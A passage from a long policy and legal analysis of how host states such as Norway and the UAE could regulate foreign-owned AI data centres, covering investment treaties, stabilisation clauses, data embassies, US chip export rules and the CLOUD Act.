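He also thinks it is probably secure enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to resist great powers. But frontier models are commercial products that foreign states may try very hard to steal. Secure hardware has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student broke an Intel security chip with a laptop in 2020, and that researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's secure-computing technologies in 2024. In a host state, a possible attacker may also have physical access to the machines, which makes an attack easier. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that existing versions for AI chips did not yet work across many chips at once.

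Joint inspection relies less on the chips. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected country stay with foreign inspectors throughout their visit. A developer's engineers could do the same at Narvik. Baker and colleagues propose testing the weights on a small trusted cluster that neither side controls alone. The host would supply and operate the computers so that it could trust the results. The developer would guard the room and monitor every connection out of it. If only a "pass" or "fail" can leave the room, the host has no practical way to extract hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

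Both sides would still have to agree on where to put the cluster. A developer might accept one in Norway surrounded by its own guards but refuse the same arrangement in Abu Dhabi. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both parties have checked. The developer would commit to fingerprints of its data and weights during the original run, then later bring the data to the neutral site for testing. Harack expects governments and companies to need a few more years of research, engineering and policymaking for a full system of this kind.

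## Contracts, investment treaties and data embassies that limit the host

A host may have the laws and instruments to supervise a data centre but have promised to limit their use, either to a company in a contract or to the company's home state in an investment treaty. These promises usually make a new safety rule expensive rather than impossible. A data embassy, which puts all or part of a site under another state's law, can remove the host's authority to make such a rule.

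### Stabilisation clauses

A stabilisation clause is a contract term that protects an investor from later changes in the host state's law. In the strict form, the state promises that new laws will not apply to the project. In the milder form, new laws apply, but the state compensates the investor for the cost of complying. Suppose a state signed the milder form for 20 years and then required safety tests that cost the operator $10 million a year. The state could owe up to $200 million, and taxpayers would be paying for tests that the company was meant to fund.

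Oil companies made these clauses common, and arbitrators have disagreed about how far they bind states. In *Texaco v. Libya* (1977), the arbitrator held Libya to its clause and ordered it to resume contracts it had ended by nationalising the companies' property. In *Kuwait v. Aminoil* (1982), most of the tribunal read a similar clause narrowly and decided that, because the clause did not expressly forbid nationalisation, Kuwait could nationalise if it paid compensation.

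A stabilisation clause can also support a claim under an investment treaty. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* lists stabilisation clauses, written tax agreements and binding permits among the commitments most likely to turn a later change of law into a treaty dispute. Quinn Emanuel is a law firm advertising to investors, so it has a reason to stress their rights, but it also describes cases that investors lost.

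Investors' lawyers already recommend these clauses for data centres. Ashurst's *Data centre dash*, a guide to projects in emerging markets, advises developers to ask for one whenever they contract with a state entity. No published agreement for an AI data centre is known to contain one, but this is only weak evidence that they are not used, because companies rarely publish such contracts.

Whether a contract limits the host state also depends on who signs it. The known contract for capacity at Narvik is between two private companies, Nscale and Microsoft. It may well settle which of them pays if Norwegian law changes, but it cannot stop Norway from changing the law. In Abu Dhabi this is less clear, because the national security adviser controls G42. If G42 promised a tenant stable rules, the tenant could argue that the state had made the promise. Some investment treaties contain an "umbrella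 clause", which turns a state's contractual promises into treaty obligations. Whether it would help the tenant depends on its wording and on whether G42 counts as part of the state.

### Fair treatment, expropriation and the right to regulate

In an investment treaty, each state promises to protect the other's investors. Most of these treaties let an investor take the host state directly to international arbitration. Tribunals usually award money and would not normally order Norway to repeal a safety law, so Norway could keep the law and pay.

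Two of the usual promises matter most for safety rules. Under *fair and equitable treatment*, the host must not act arbitrarily and must respect expectations it created through specific commitments. The promise on *indirect expropriation* covers measures that leave the investor as owner but destroy most of the investment's value, such as revoking a permit without which a site cannot operate. But under the police powers doctrine, a state owes no compensation for regulation that protects public welfare if it acts in good faith, does not discriminate and keeps the burden proportionate.

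The tobacco company Philip Morris invoked these rules against Uruguay in 2010, after the country limited each cigarette brand to a single variety and required health warnings to cover 80 percent of the packet. Philip Morris had to withdraw 7 of its 13 products. It brought its claim under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay, because a Swiss company owned its Uruguayan business.

The tribunal rejected every claim in 2016. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's case summary, *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2018), the arbitrators agreed unanimously that there was no expropriation, because the company could still sell cigarettes and Uruguay had validly used its police powers. A majority also found the treatment fair. They asked only whether the rules were a reasonable attempt to deal with a real health problem, and did not require Uruguay to prove that the rules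 had reduced smoking. Given how widely governments had recognised the harm, the company could expect only "progressively more stringent regulation". Philip Morris had to pay the costs of the arbitration and $7 million towards Uruguay's legal expenses.

The decision helps host states, but AI safety rules have less support than tobacco controls. Uruguay could rely on decades of medical evidence, a World Health Organization treaty and submissions from international health bodies. Even so, one of the three arbitrators dissented, finding that the single-variety rule was arbitrary because it had no logical connection to its aim. IISD doubts whether tribunals would give states as much freedom where the science is less settled and no such treaty exists. An international agreement on AI safety standards would therefore strengthen a host's legal defence, even if the agreement had no inspectors.

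A dispute over nuclear power cost Germany more. After Germany sped up its exit from nuclear energy in 2011, the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall claimed €4.3 billion for the early closure of two plants. Germany settled in 2021 for €1.425 billion, about a third of the claim. The settlement shows what a wealthy government may pay to end such a dispute, although it does not show that Germany broke the treaty.

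*Windstream v. Canada* is closer to regulating an uncertain risk. The province of Ontario suspended offshore wind development, citing scientific uncertainty, although Windstream already had a contract to sell electricity. The tribunal awarded the company 25.2 million Canadian dollars, objecting that the government had done little to resolve the uncertainty and had left the company in limbo. A host that suspended large training runs until the risks were better understood would be wise to fund the research, set a review date and tell the developer what would end the suspension.

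### A safety rule before and after construction

Suppose Norway required notice of every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and tests of the model during the run, and let officials order a pause. A company that chose its site after the law took effect would have almost no treaty claim, because it would have known the rule when it invested. It could still complain if officials applied the law more harshly to foreign owners than to Norwegian ones.

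A company may have protected investments before it starts building. Quinn Emanuel notes that land, permits and grid-connection rights can all qualify, and Windstream won compensation for a project it had not yet built. The safest time to announce a rule is therefore before the government gives an investor any specific assurance, which may be years before the first chips arrive.

For a site already in operation, the result would depend largely on how much the rule took away:

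- **Reporting and chip registers** would cost little and leave the business intact. A claim of expropriation would almost certainly fail.
- **Tests and pauses** would cost more. If they stopped all the chips for two weeks twice a year, the site would lose about 8 percent of its capacity. Philip Morris lost more than half its products without suffering an expropriation, and a developer could use many of the idle chips for inference.
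- **A ban on frontier training** would hurt a site built for that purpose, though its owner could still sell inference. The outcome would turn on the difference in revenue and on what officials had promised.
- **Permanent closure** would most resemble the German nuclear case and could lead to a claim for most of the site's value.

Under the fair-treatment test, a tribunal would also consider the state's earlier promises. Spain guaranteed generous prices for renewable electricity and then cut them between 2010 and 2014. Investors brought more than fifty arbitrations, claiming over $10 billion. Those who had relied only on general legislation had less success, and two early claims, *Charanne* and *Isolux*, failed. Those with more specific assurances recovered large sums, including €101 million in one case and €300 million in another, which Spain has asked a panel to annul. In such a case, a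 letter telling Nscale that no new duties would apply to Narvik would count for much more than a minister's speech welcoming data centres, which would probably count for little.

The Norwegian proposals for a data-centre licence and a duty to report what the computing power is used for give investors some warning, and anyone who commits money now can hardly expect the rules to stay the same. But the proposals are mainly about electricity and national control, so a company could still argue that it did not foresee a duty to test AI models.

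Even a neutral threshold could also look like a measure against foreigners if only one or two sites in Norway were large enough for such runs and foreigners owned them. Norway would need to show that it based the threshold on the risk. It would also have to monitor its local authorities, because international law treats a municipality's acts as the state's.

### Treaty protection in the UAE and Norway

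An American company that invests directly in the UAE has no investment treaty to rely on, according to UNCTAD's *United Arab Emirates*, a list kept by the United Nations' trade and development body. The two countries signed a framework agreement on trade and investment in 2004, which the list shows as not in force. Companies from many other countries do have a treaty:

| Investor's home | Treaty with the UAE signed | In force since |
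|---|---|---|
| United States | None | – |
| United Kingdom | 1992 | December 1993 |
| Switzerland | 1998 | August 1999 |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 2004 | November 2007 |
| Singapore | 2011 | May 2012 |
| Netherlands | 2013 | Not in force |
| Mauritius | 2015 | December 2017 |
| Japan | 2018 | August 2020 |
| Canada | 2025 | Not in force |

The partners in Stargate UAE therefore have different rights. G42 is Emirati, so it would not normally count as a foreign investor. SoftBank could rely on the Japanese treaty if it holds a qualifying investment in the project. OpenAI and Oracle would have no treaty claim if they held their interests directly, but could gain one by holding them through a subsidiary in Luxembourg or Singapore.

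Ashurst recommends this kind of routing, and investors in the UAE seem to use it widely. The UAE's treaties with Switzerland, Belgium and Luxembourg, and Mauritius cover most of the foreign investment that falls under any Emirati treaty, according to OECD's *Modernising the UAE's investment treaties*. Some treaties deny protection to companies that do no real business in their supposed home country.

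The company must also set up its ownership structure before a dispute is foreseeable. Philip Morris challenged Australia's tobacco rules under another treaty, but lost in 2015 without a hearing on the merits because it had reorganised its ownership when the dispute was already foreseeable. The tribunal called this an abuse of rights. A developer that moved its Emirati contracts to Luxembourg after the UAE published a draft safety law could fail for the same reason.

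The older treaties are the most favourable to investors, because they describe their protections broadly and leave more to the arbitrators. The UAE has used tighter wording consistently only in treaties since about 2017. Ending the older ones would not help soon, because many contain "sunset" periods during which existing investments stay protected. These often last 15 to 20 years, in which time a data centre's owner could replace its chips several times.

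A new trade agreement between Britain and the six Gulf states, including the UAE, could add a different obstacle. They reached it on 20 May 2026, according to the UK government's *UK-Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) trade deal* (2026), and UNCTAD lists it as not yet in force. White & Case's *Gulf co-operation council and the United Kingdom conclude FTA negotiations* reports that it protects companies against forced disclosure of source code and leaves the 1992 treaty between Britain and the UAE in place. A safety law that made a British developer hand over its training code might conflict with the trade agreement, but a test that released only the model's results would be easier to defend.

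In Norway, the most relevant agreement for Narvik is with Britain, because Nscale is a British company. The agreement covers investment and has been in force between the two countries since September 2022, as EFTA's *United Kingdom* records. The UK government's *Summary of the free trade agreement (FTA) between the UK and Norway* (2021) lists four main commitments to investors:

- access to the market without limits such as caps on foreign ownership
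- treatment no worse than that of local investors
- the benefit of better terms that either side gives in later trade agreements
- freedom from conditions such as a duty to buy local products

All four have listed exceptions, and none provides for compensation for a loss in value. A duty to report training runs would be consistent with all four if it applied equally to Norwegian and foreign sites. Parties in Norway's parliament want the government to study two ideas that would be more open to challenge: Norwegian ownership of important data centres, and setting aside computing capacity for Norwegian interests.

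Microsoft would need a different treaty to bring a claim over Narvik. It is a tenant there, so its main asset is a contract. The treaty would have to cover contractual rights and be in force between Norway and the home country of whichever Microsoft company signed the contract. Even stable Nordic countries can face such claims. The Chinese company Huawei has been pursuing a claim against Sweden since January 2022 over its exclusion from the Swedish 5G network on security grounds.

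### Data embassies and the Saudi draft law

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where the host agrees that another state's law applies. Estonia and Luxembourg created the first by treaty in 2017. Estonia runs much of its government online and had suffered large cyber attacks in 2007, so it wanted copies of essential registers in a safe place abroad. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

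These embassies protect government records, which nobody would want to regulate as AI development. Newer versions are open to commercial computing. Bahraini law lets foreign law govern designated cloud services, with approval case by case. Saudi Arabia went further in April 2025, when it published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes the draft's data embassies as private data centres that host a foreign entity's data, applications and services under a foreign country's law. The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) still called it a draft.

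The models differ in how much of the site they place under foreign law. The table's last column shows what the host would keep if the agreement reserved nothing more for it.

| Model | What foreign law governs | What the host keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia in Luxembourg | State data in premises with diplomatic-style protection | Everything outside the premises |
| Bahrain's cloud law | Services that Bahrain has approved | The choice to approve, and authority over the building |
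| Saudi private hub | The whole hub, which the guest country alone operates | Land, power supply and imports |
| Saudi extended hub | Work that the operator or its users place under the guest's law | Authority over the rest of the site |
| Saudi virtual hub | Foreign work in a shared data centre | Authority over the building and other customers' work |

The land remains the host's territory in every case, as it does under an ordinary embassy, but the host gives up the right to apply and enforce its own law there. Suppose the United States operated a private hub in Saudi Arabia and an American developer trained a frontier model in it. A Saudi law on training would not apply inside the hub, and Saudi inspectors would need American consent to enter. The host-state proposal relies on Saudi Arabia being able to regulate the training and inspect the site without that consent.

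Saudi Arabia could still count chips at customs and measure the electricity entering the hub, though batteries inside could mask the signs of a training run in the meter readings. It could also physically cut off the power, but doing so would probably breach the agreement that created the hub. In a virtual hub, Saudi officials could enter the building but would have no authority over the foreign customer's computing.

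The concession would also be hard to withdraw. Saudi Arabia could repeal its own law more easily than Luxembourg could leave a treaty. But a company that had built a data centre in reliance on the law's guarantee of American jurisdiction might argue that the repeal breached a specific commitment and claim compensation under an investment treaty.

One reason for a host to accept these terms is that embassy status reassures foreign governments and companies that the host will not read their data. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that analysts and people in the industry also saw the Saudi law as a way to obtain advanced chips that American export rules then kept from the country. If so, Saudi Arabia would be giving up legal authority over the chips in order to get them.

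The World Economic Forum's framework for digital embassies, its term for these arrangements, is meant to make guests trust them. It recommends strictly defining and logging every request by the host for access to data, and letting guests encrypt their data without giving anyone else the key. Both measures would make it harder for the host to examine a model. The framework also calls for independent audits, suitable AI safety evaluations and oversight by a body such as a joint commission. A host could use such a commission to keep some influence over safety, but only if the guest agreed to give the commission the necessary powers.

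### Safety exceptions and conditions in the first permit

A host can avoid many of these limits by drafting its contracts and permits carefully. It can confine a stabilisation clause to taxes and electricity charges and state that laws on safety and national security may change. It can also write safety conditions into the first permit, if it has a law to base them on. The permit should set the initial threshold and tests and provide that the regulator will revise them as AI advances. An investor who accepts such a permit can't easily claim that it expected the threshold and tests to stay the same.

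Data embassies allow a similar compromise. Foreign law could govern privacy and access to stored data, while the host's law continued to govern large training runs. The agreement could also exclude training above a threshold from the embassy. Neither limit would hurt a foreign government that only wanted a safe copy of its tax records. A developer that wanted to keep its model secret would probably accept chip counts and reports of chip-hours more readily than tests of the weights.

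Recent Emirati agreements with Hungary and Indonesia, among others, confirm that states may regulate for legitimate public purposes without this counting as expropriation. Older treaties are hard to change because the other state has to agree. The OECD suggests joint statements on how to interpret them, or a single agreement that would amend many treaties at once, and over 100 governments are studying both options. A joint statement has to fit the ordinary meaning of the treaty, so it could clarify that fair treatment allows safety testing but could not remove the promise of fair treatment.

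Safety conditions carry the least legal risk when a host sets them before a company invests, but that is also when the company can most easily build elsewhere. Quinn Emanuel points out that a host has more practical leverage once the company has sunk its money than while the host is competing for the project. Norway may be able to insist on early conditions anyway, because so many data centres are waiting for power there. A Gulf state trying to reassure investors after the Iranian attacks has less room to insist.

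## United States control over chips, operators and models abroad

Even under a well-drafted host-state law, the data centre would still be full of American chips, and often run by an American company and used by an American developer. The US government can stop new chips from reaching the site and give orders to the American companies involved. It routinely uses export licences, but it has used its authority over operators mainly to obtain data, and it no longer has an export control written specifically for model weights.

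### Chip approvals for the UAE

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides who may receive advanced AI chips abroad. Its rules cover chips made in Taiwan as well as in the United States, because they extend to foreign products made with American technology. The rules also apply after delivery, so a company in Abu Dhabi may need a new licence to pass its chips to another company there.

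The May 2025 partnership promised the UAE access to such chips but did not end licensing. In November 2025 the US government approved sales to G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the capacity of the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor compliance continuously. The statement does not list the requirements.

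A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 replaced case-by-case licences with a list of approved recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* sets out who may now receive AI chips in the country:

| Recipient in the UAE | Individual licence | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
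| G42 and Core42, its cloud business | Not needed | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed | No expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor | Needed | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| All other companies | Needed | May apply to join the list |

A shipment is exempt from licensing only if the company receiving the chips and every end user of those chips are on the list. Anthropic, for example, is not on it and would have to apply before it could import chips of its own. The Secretary of Commerce decides applications within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. They consider the applicant's compliance record as well as American security and foreign policy interests.

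The rule requires no specific undertakings from the companies it lists. Those are in the earlier licences and the agreement between the two governments. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that some Emirati companies had already built compliance systems to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion (the resale or transfer of chips to forbidden users). The firm expects American officials to want similar systems from other companies.

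The rule also creates no special procedure for removing an approved company, but BIS would not need one. Export rules are exempt from the usual American requirements for advance notice and public comment. This rule took effect four days before its official publication, and BIS could remove a company just as quickly. Other restrictions still apply after approval, including those on military uses and on users headquartered in China.

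G42 has the least secure position. Its approval lapses 270 days after the rule took effect unless BIS extends it, and to keep its status G42 must become a US company by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define becoming a US company. It could mean moving the headquarters, reincorporating or selling control to Americans. Any of these could bring G42, the builder of the Abu Dhabi campus, under US nationality jurisdiction. The UAE would still have territorial jurisdiction, but it could no longer count on imposing safety duties quietly through G42's contracts, because the US government could order G42 not to include them.

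Losing approval would stop new shipments without switching off chips already installed. But the UAE has completed only 4 percent of its planned campus, so it needs many more chips than it has. The US government therefore has the most power over the site while the campus is growing, and would have less if the UAE ever had most of the chips it wanted.

BIS also claims some authority over chips already in use. Its rules forbid anyone to service or otherwise deal in a chip they know was exported illegally. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on chips for companies with Chinese parents. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), "until further notice" the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using or servicing installed chips. BIS could therefore change this position later, at least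 for chips with a disputed export history.

### Norway under the same regulations

Companies can generally send advanced chips to Norway without a US licence, because Norway is outside the groups of countries that the US government restricts (Covington, 2026). Nothing comparable to the UAE list determines who may own chips at Narvik.

Use of those chips is more restricted. From 2009, BIS held that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could therefore rent one in another country. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 largely prevents this. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if its advanced chips supply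 a "significant" amount of computing to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and so scores about 15,800, which makes the threshold roughly 760 H100s. Microsoft has ordered 30,000 newer chips for Narvik, so a small fraction of that site's chips would be enough to require a licence.

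The duty can arise long after delivery. If Nscale began renting that much capacity to a Chinese company in 2028, it would need an American licence even if it had bought the chips for another customer. Data centres that already supplied such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain one, 90 days from 19 November. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. It requires data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

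The US government is therefore already regulating a foreign data centre according to who uses its computers and how much they use, which is close to what Norway would do under the host-state proposal. The US government's legal basis is the American technology inside the machines, whereas Norway's would be their location.

Norway could also lose its freedom from licensing. The November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, and the Secretary of Commerce can designate further countries after consulting one other senior official. In those five countries, chips for companies with American headquarters remain exempt if the exporter files reports. If the Secretary designated Norway on the same terms, chips that Nscale bought for European customers would need a licence, while Microsoft could still receive chips without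 one.

BIS also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and may respond with measures such as import restrictions, new chip licences and a lower standing in the export-control system. A US government determined to oppose a Norwegian safety law would have these tools available, although such a law would not be evasion and none of these American rules mentions such laws. The White House is also involved, since BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule.

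### American operators in other countries

An operator's nationality gives its home state a way to influence chips that are already abroad. Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 projects to estimate how far this influence extends. They asked an AI search tool the same question about each of 193 countries, followed up with ordinary searches, and checked by hand every entry taken from news articles, government announcements and industry reports. The projects spanned 123 countries and had a recorded value of $360 billion, which they used as a proxy for computing capacity because chip details are public for few projects.

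| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| The host country's own | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies are known to run fewer than one project in five, but those projects make up 48 percent of the total value. If all the unidentified operators were also American, the share would be 84 percent. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for three-quarters of the value.

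Richardson and colleagues estimated how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over, based on either territory or the operator's nationality. They took the 54 percent of capacity in the United States and added 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, which gives 76 percent. Using the AI share of 56 percent instead raises the total to 80 percent. Both figures may be too high, because public information about Chinese data centres is scarce and American companies probably run few of them.

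The data end in the third quarter of 2024, so they exclude Stargate UAE and Narvik. They include planned data centres as well as working ones, and the researchers say that their results indicate only the general pattern. Investment value is also only a rough guide to computing power, because it depends partly on land, labour and bulk discounts. Still, the gap between 56 percent and 19 percent of AI value is large enough to support the view that a host is much more likely to be regulating an American operator than a domestic one.

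Narvik shows how the definition of an operator affects such figures. The British company Nscale runs the site and Microsoft will sell cloud services from it, so both would count as operators in the study. The US government could give orders to Microsoft because it is a US company, but would have to deal with Nscale in other ways.

American authority also extends to individuals. Under a policy BIS announced in May 2025, American citizens and companies may need a licence to support AI training for a Chinese company anywhere in the world if they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American engineer working in Narvik, Norway, for the British company Nscale would have to comply.

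### The CLOUD Act

The best-known use of nationality jurisdiction over foreign data centres began in 2013, when American prosecutors served a warrant on Microsoft for a customer's emails that the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. A provider subject to American jurisdiction must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them. The provider retrieves the data itself, so the host government might never learn of the warrant.

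The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask the court to cancel or change a disclosure order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and obeying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The court then weighs the interests of both governments. Britain concluded the first such agreement. If the law of any other country forbids disclosure, the provider must rely on the courts' general practice of showing respect for foreign law, which gives it less certainty.

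The Act helps investigators obtain stored data in criminal cases, which could include training records or even model weights on an American company's servers abroad. It does not authorise the government to halt a training run, change a model or refuse a customer. If only the customer holds the encryption key, the cloud company can hand over only an unreadable file.

But Congress could give an AI law the same reach, for example by requiring American operators to report large training runs at all their sites, including those in Norway. Richardson and colleagues expect the US government would have to negotiate such claims with host countries, as it did after the CLOUD Act. China also has laws that require its companies to provide data they hold abroad.

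### Updates, encryption keys and model weights

A host state could seize every chip in a data centre and still be unable to use the models stored there. A developer can encrypt the weights and keep the keys in another country. The cloud operator may also run the data centre's login, scheduling and security systems from abroad. Without the keys and these systems, the host's engineers would need to install new software before they could use the machines.

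If the host obtained a working copy of a model, the copy would keep running, but the developer would no longer fix its security flaws or replace it with a better model. This could be a serious loss within months for a government that mainly wanted to give its citizens good AI services. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous model would lose much less, since it does not need the developer's help to keep a model switched off.

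Most US control over models abroad belongs to their developers. OpenAI decides where its weights go and which version its customers get, and the US government can decide these things only if a law covers them or OpenAI agrees. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) created such a law, an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS never enforced the framework and formally withdrew it, including the control on weights, in November 2026. A developer can therefore generally send weights to a data centre in Norway without a licence, though restrictions on military and other dangerous uses still apply. The government could restore the control with another rule.

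### When the host and the home state give opposite orders

Suppose Norway has passed a law on AI training, and OpenAI is training a model at Narvik on chips it rents from Microsoft. The Norwegian Communications Authority, Nkom, orders the companies to disclose their test results and pause the training run. The US government forbids them to do either.

Norway can enter Nscale's buildings, fine the company and stop the machines. Nscale is British, so the United States can't command it as one of its own companies. But Nscale is developing sites in Texas and West Virginia, where the United States has territorial jurisdiction, and it needs Nvidia's chips at all its sites. American officials could threaten both the American sites and the chip supply. Microsoft has assets and staff in the United States and customers in Norway, so both governments can punish it. The United States has more power over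 OpenAI than Norway does. Norway can cut off OpenAI's use of the chips at Narvik, but may have little else to threaten it with.

Which government prevails then depends on the kind of order:

| Conflict | Norway's means | American means | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway orders a pause; the US forbids it | Disconnect the chips | Punish Microsoft afterwards | The run stops in Norway |
| The US orders Microsoft to stop; Norway wants the service to continue | Seize the site | Make Microsoft withdraw its software and keys | Microsoft's service stops |
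| Norway demands records kept at Narvik; the US forbids disclosure | Search the site and copy them | Punish Microsoft if it helps | Norway gets the records, unless they are encrypted |
| Norway demands records kept in the US; the US forbids disclosure | Fine Microsoft or bar it from the site | Punish Microsoft or OpenAI | The records probably stay in the US |

Either government can stop the work, but neither can easily force it to continue if the other objects. This favours a host whose main aim is to prevent unsafe training on its territory. It is less useful to a host that wants to learn about a model, because the most important test results are usually in the developer's offices. Norway could get round this by refusing to let a training run begin until it received those results, so it would not have to extract them from California.

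Neither outcome in Norway binds the developer elsewhere. If OpenAI had saved a recent copy of the weights in Texas, the US government could let it continue there the next day.

US courts may excuse a company for breaking American law abroad if the government of the country where it acted compelled it to. The company has to show that it was actually compelled, so a Norwegian request that it could have refused without penalty would not help. A clearly worded Norwegian order would therefore protect Microsoft better than an informal agreement with Nkom.

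The US government also bars companies from answering some questions from host governments. Its anti-boycott rules, which BIS enforces, generally prohibit American companies from telling a foreign government whether they do business with Israel when the question supports a boycott. An exception lets Americans established in a foreign country follow local law on their business there, including by supplying information within that country. The US government could similarly ban companies from giving AI safety records to a host government, with or without such an exception.

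The United States was the host in the best-documented conflict over a data centre. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury ordered SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over records from its US data centre. SWIFT complied, and in 2006 Belgium's privacy commission found that it had broken Belgian law. The United States got the data for years because the machines were on its soil. But it could not stop SWIFT from later changing its systems to keep messages between European banks in Europe. It then had to negotiate with the EU for access to those messages, and the two made an agreement in 2010.

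### Host influence as an American security risk

An August 2026 Brookings paper warns that host governments may lawfully compel companies to disclose data or "alter operations", and that even close allies have laws and intelligence services that do not always serve American interests. A host state that passed a safety law would be using this kind of power for a purpose that American officials might or might not share.

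The paper also raises the concern that dependence on host states would build up over time. If developers placed much of their training abroad, host states could use this as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and the developers could not move quickly because replacing large sites is slow and expensive. Brookings compares this to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it doubts that AI data centres will become as concentrated. It still thinks that the United States might take on new military commitments to protect them.

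These warnings support part of the case for host-state power, and they come from writers who consider that power dangerous. They are not evidence that any host has it yet. The paper defines a research programme and leaves its assessment of likelihood to later papers. It contains no example of a host using a data centre to influence American policy. The project was funded by Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which owns data centres in many countries.

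Brookings asks which kinds of AI work the United States should allow in which countries, and on what conditions. It mentions technical, contractual and diplomatic protections but does not choose among them. Judging by existing export rules, the US government could respond in several ways to a host that sought more influence.

- **Keep frontier training at home.** BIS could approve chips for a foreign site only if the owner used them for inference or kept each cluster small. The host would then have finished models to regulate but no frontier training.
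- **Require American operators.** The condition on G42 and the exemption for companies headquartered in the United States already push in this direction.
- **Bargain for legal immunity.** The US government could offer chips in return for a promise not to apply certain laws to American tenants, or for a data embassy under American law.
- **Threaten trade.** It could use import restrictions or new licence requirements against a host that refused to change its rules.
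- **Agree on common duties.** If the host's tests matched those that American agencies wanted, a developer could run them once and give the results to both governments.

Each of the first four would harm American interests in some way. Developers want foreign sites partly because power and grid connections in the United States are slow to obtain, so a ban on foreign training would put more pressure on American sites. A chip embargo on Norway would hurt Microsoft and Nvidia as well as Norway. The US government also wants other countries to buy American AI technology, and under an executive order of July 2025 it promotes exports of complete packages of chips, software and models. Richardson and colleagues add that restrictions may encourage other countries to develop substitutes, which would weaken export controls in the long run. Because of these drawbacks, an American threat is less credible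 if Norway imposes only a modest reporting duty than if it claims the power to halt training.

### American conditions as a precedent for hosts

Companies already accept detailed duties at foreign data centres under US export rules, which also weakens a common objection to the host-state proposal, that they would never accept such duties. In October 2024 BIS began to pre-approve data centres abroad that met standards for physical security and cybersecurity, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. A January 2026 rule on chips for China, printed in the Federal Register, required recipients to check their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. G42 and Humain had to meet security and reporting requirements before they could buy their chips, and the November 2026 rule requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers.

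Operators are therefore already familiar with several of the duties a host might impose, including identifying large customers and protecting the site. Norwegian versions of these duties would add little cost if Norway asked for the same information in the same form. Norway could require an operator to give Nkom a copy of the ownership checks it makes for BIS, so Nkom could see which companies are behind the direct customers on the operator's list. Norway would first need to check that no American licence condition prevented the operator from sharing them.

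The precedent is weaker for tests and pauses. BIS designed its rules to keep computing power from China and to prevent theft and diversion. None of the published conditions requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or give notice of an ordinary American training run. Operators also accepted the American duties in exchange for chips they could not get elsewhere, whereas Norway offers electricity, land and a cool climate, which companies can also find in other countries.

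## Whether companies would comply, delay or leave

Norway can offer a data centre power, land and a cold climate, but a company that dislikes Norwegian rules may find the same things in Finland or Canada. How seriously Norway should take a threat to leave depends largely on when the company makes it. Before construction, the company would lose little more than its planning work. Once the site is running, it would lose income and have to find somewhere else to run its chips.

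### The obsolescing bargain

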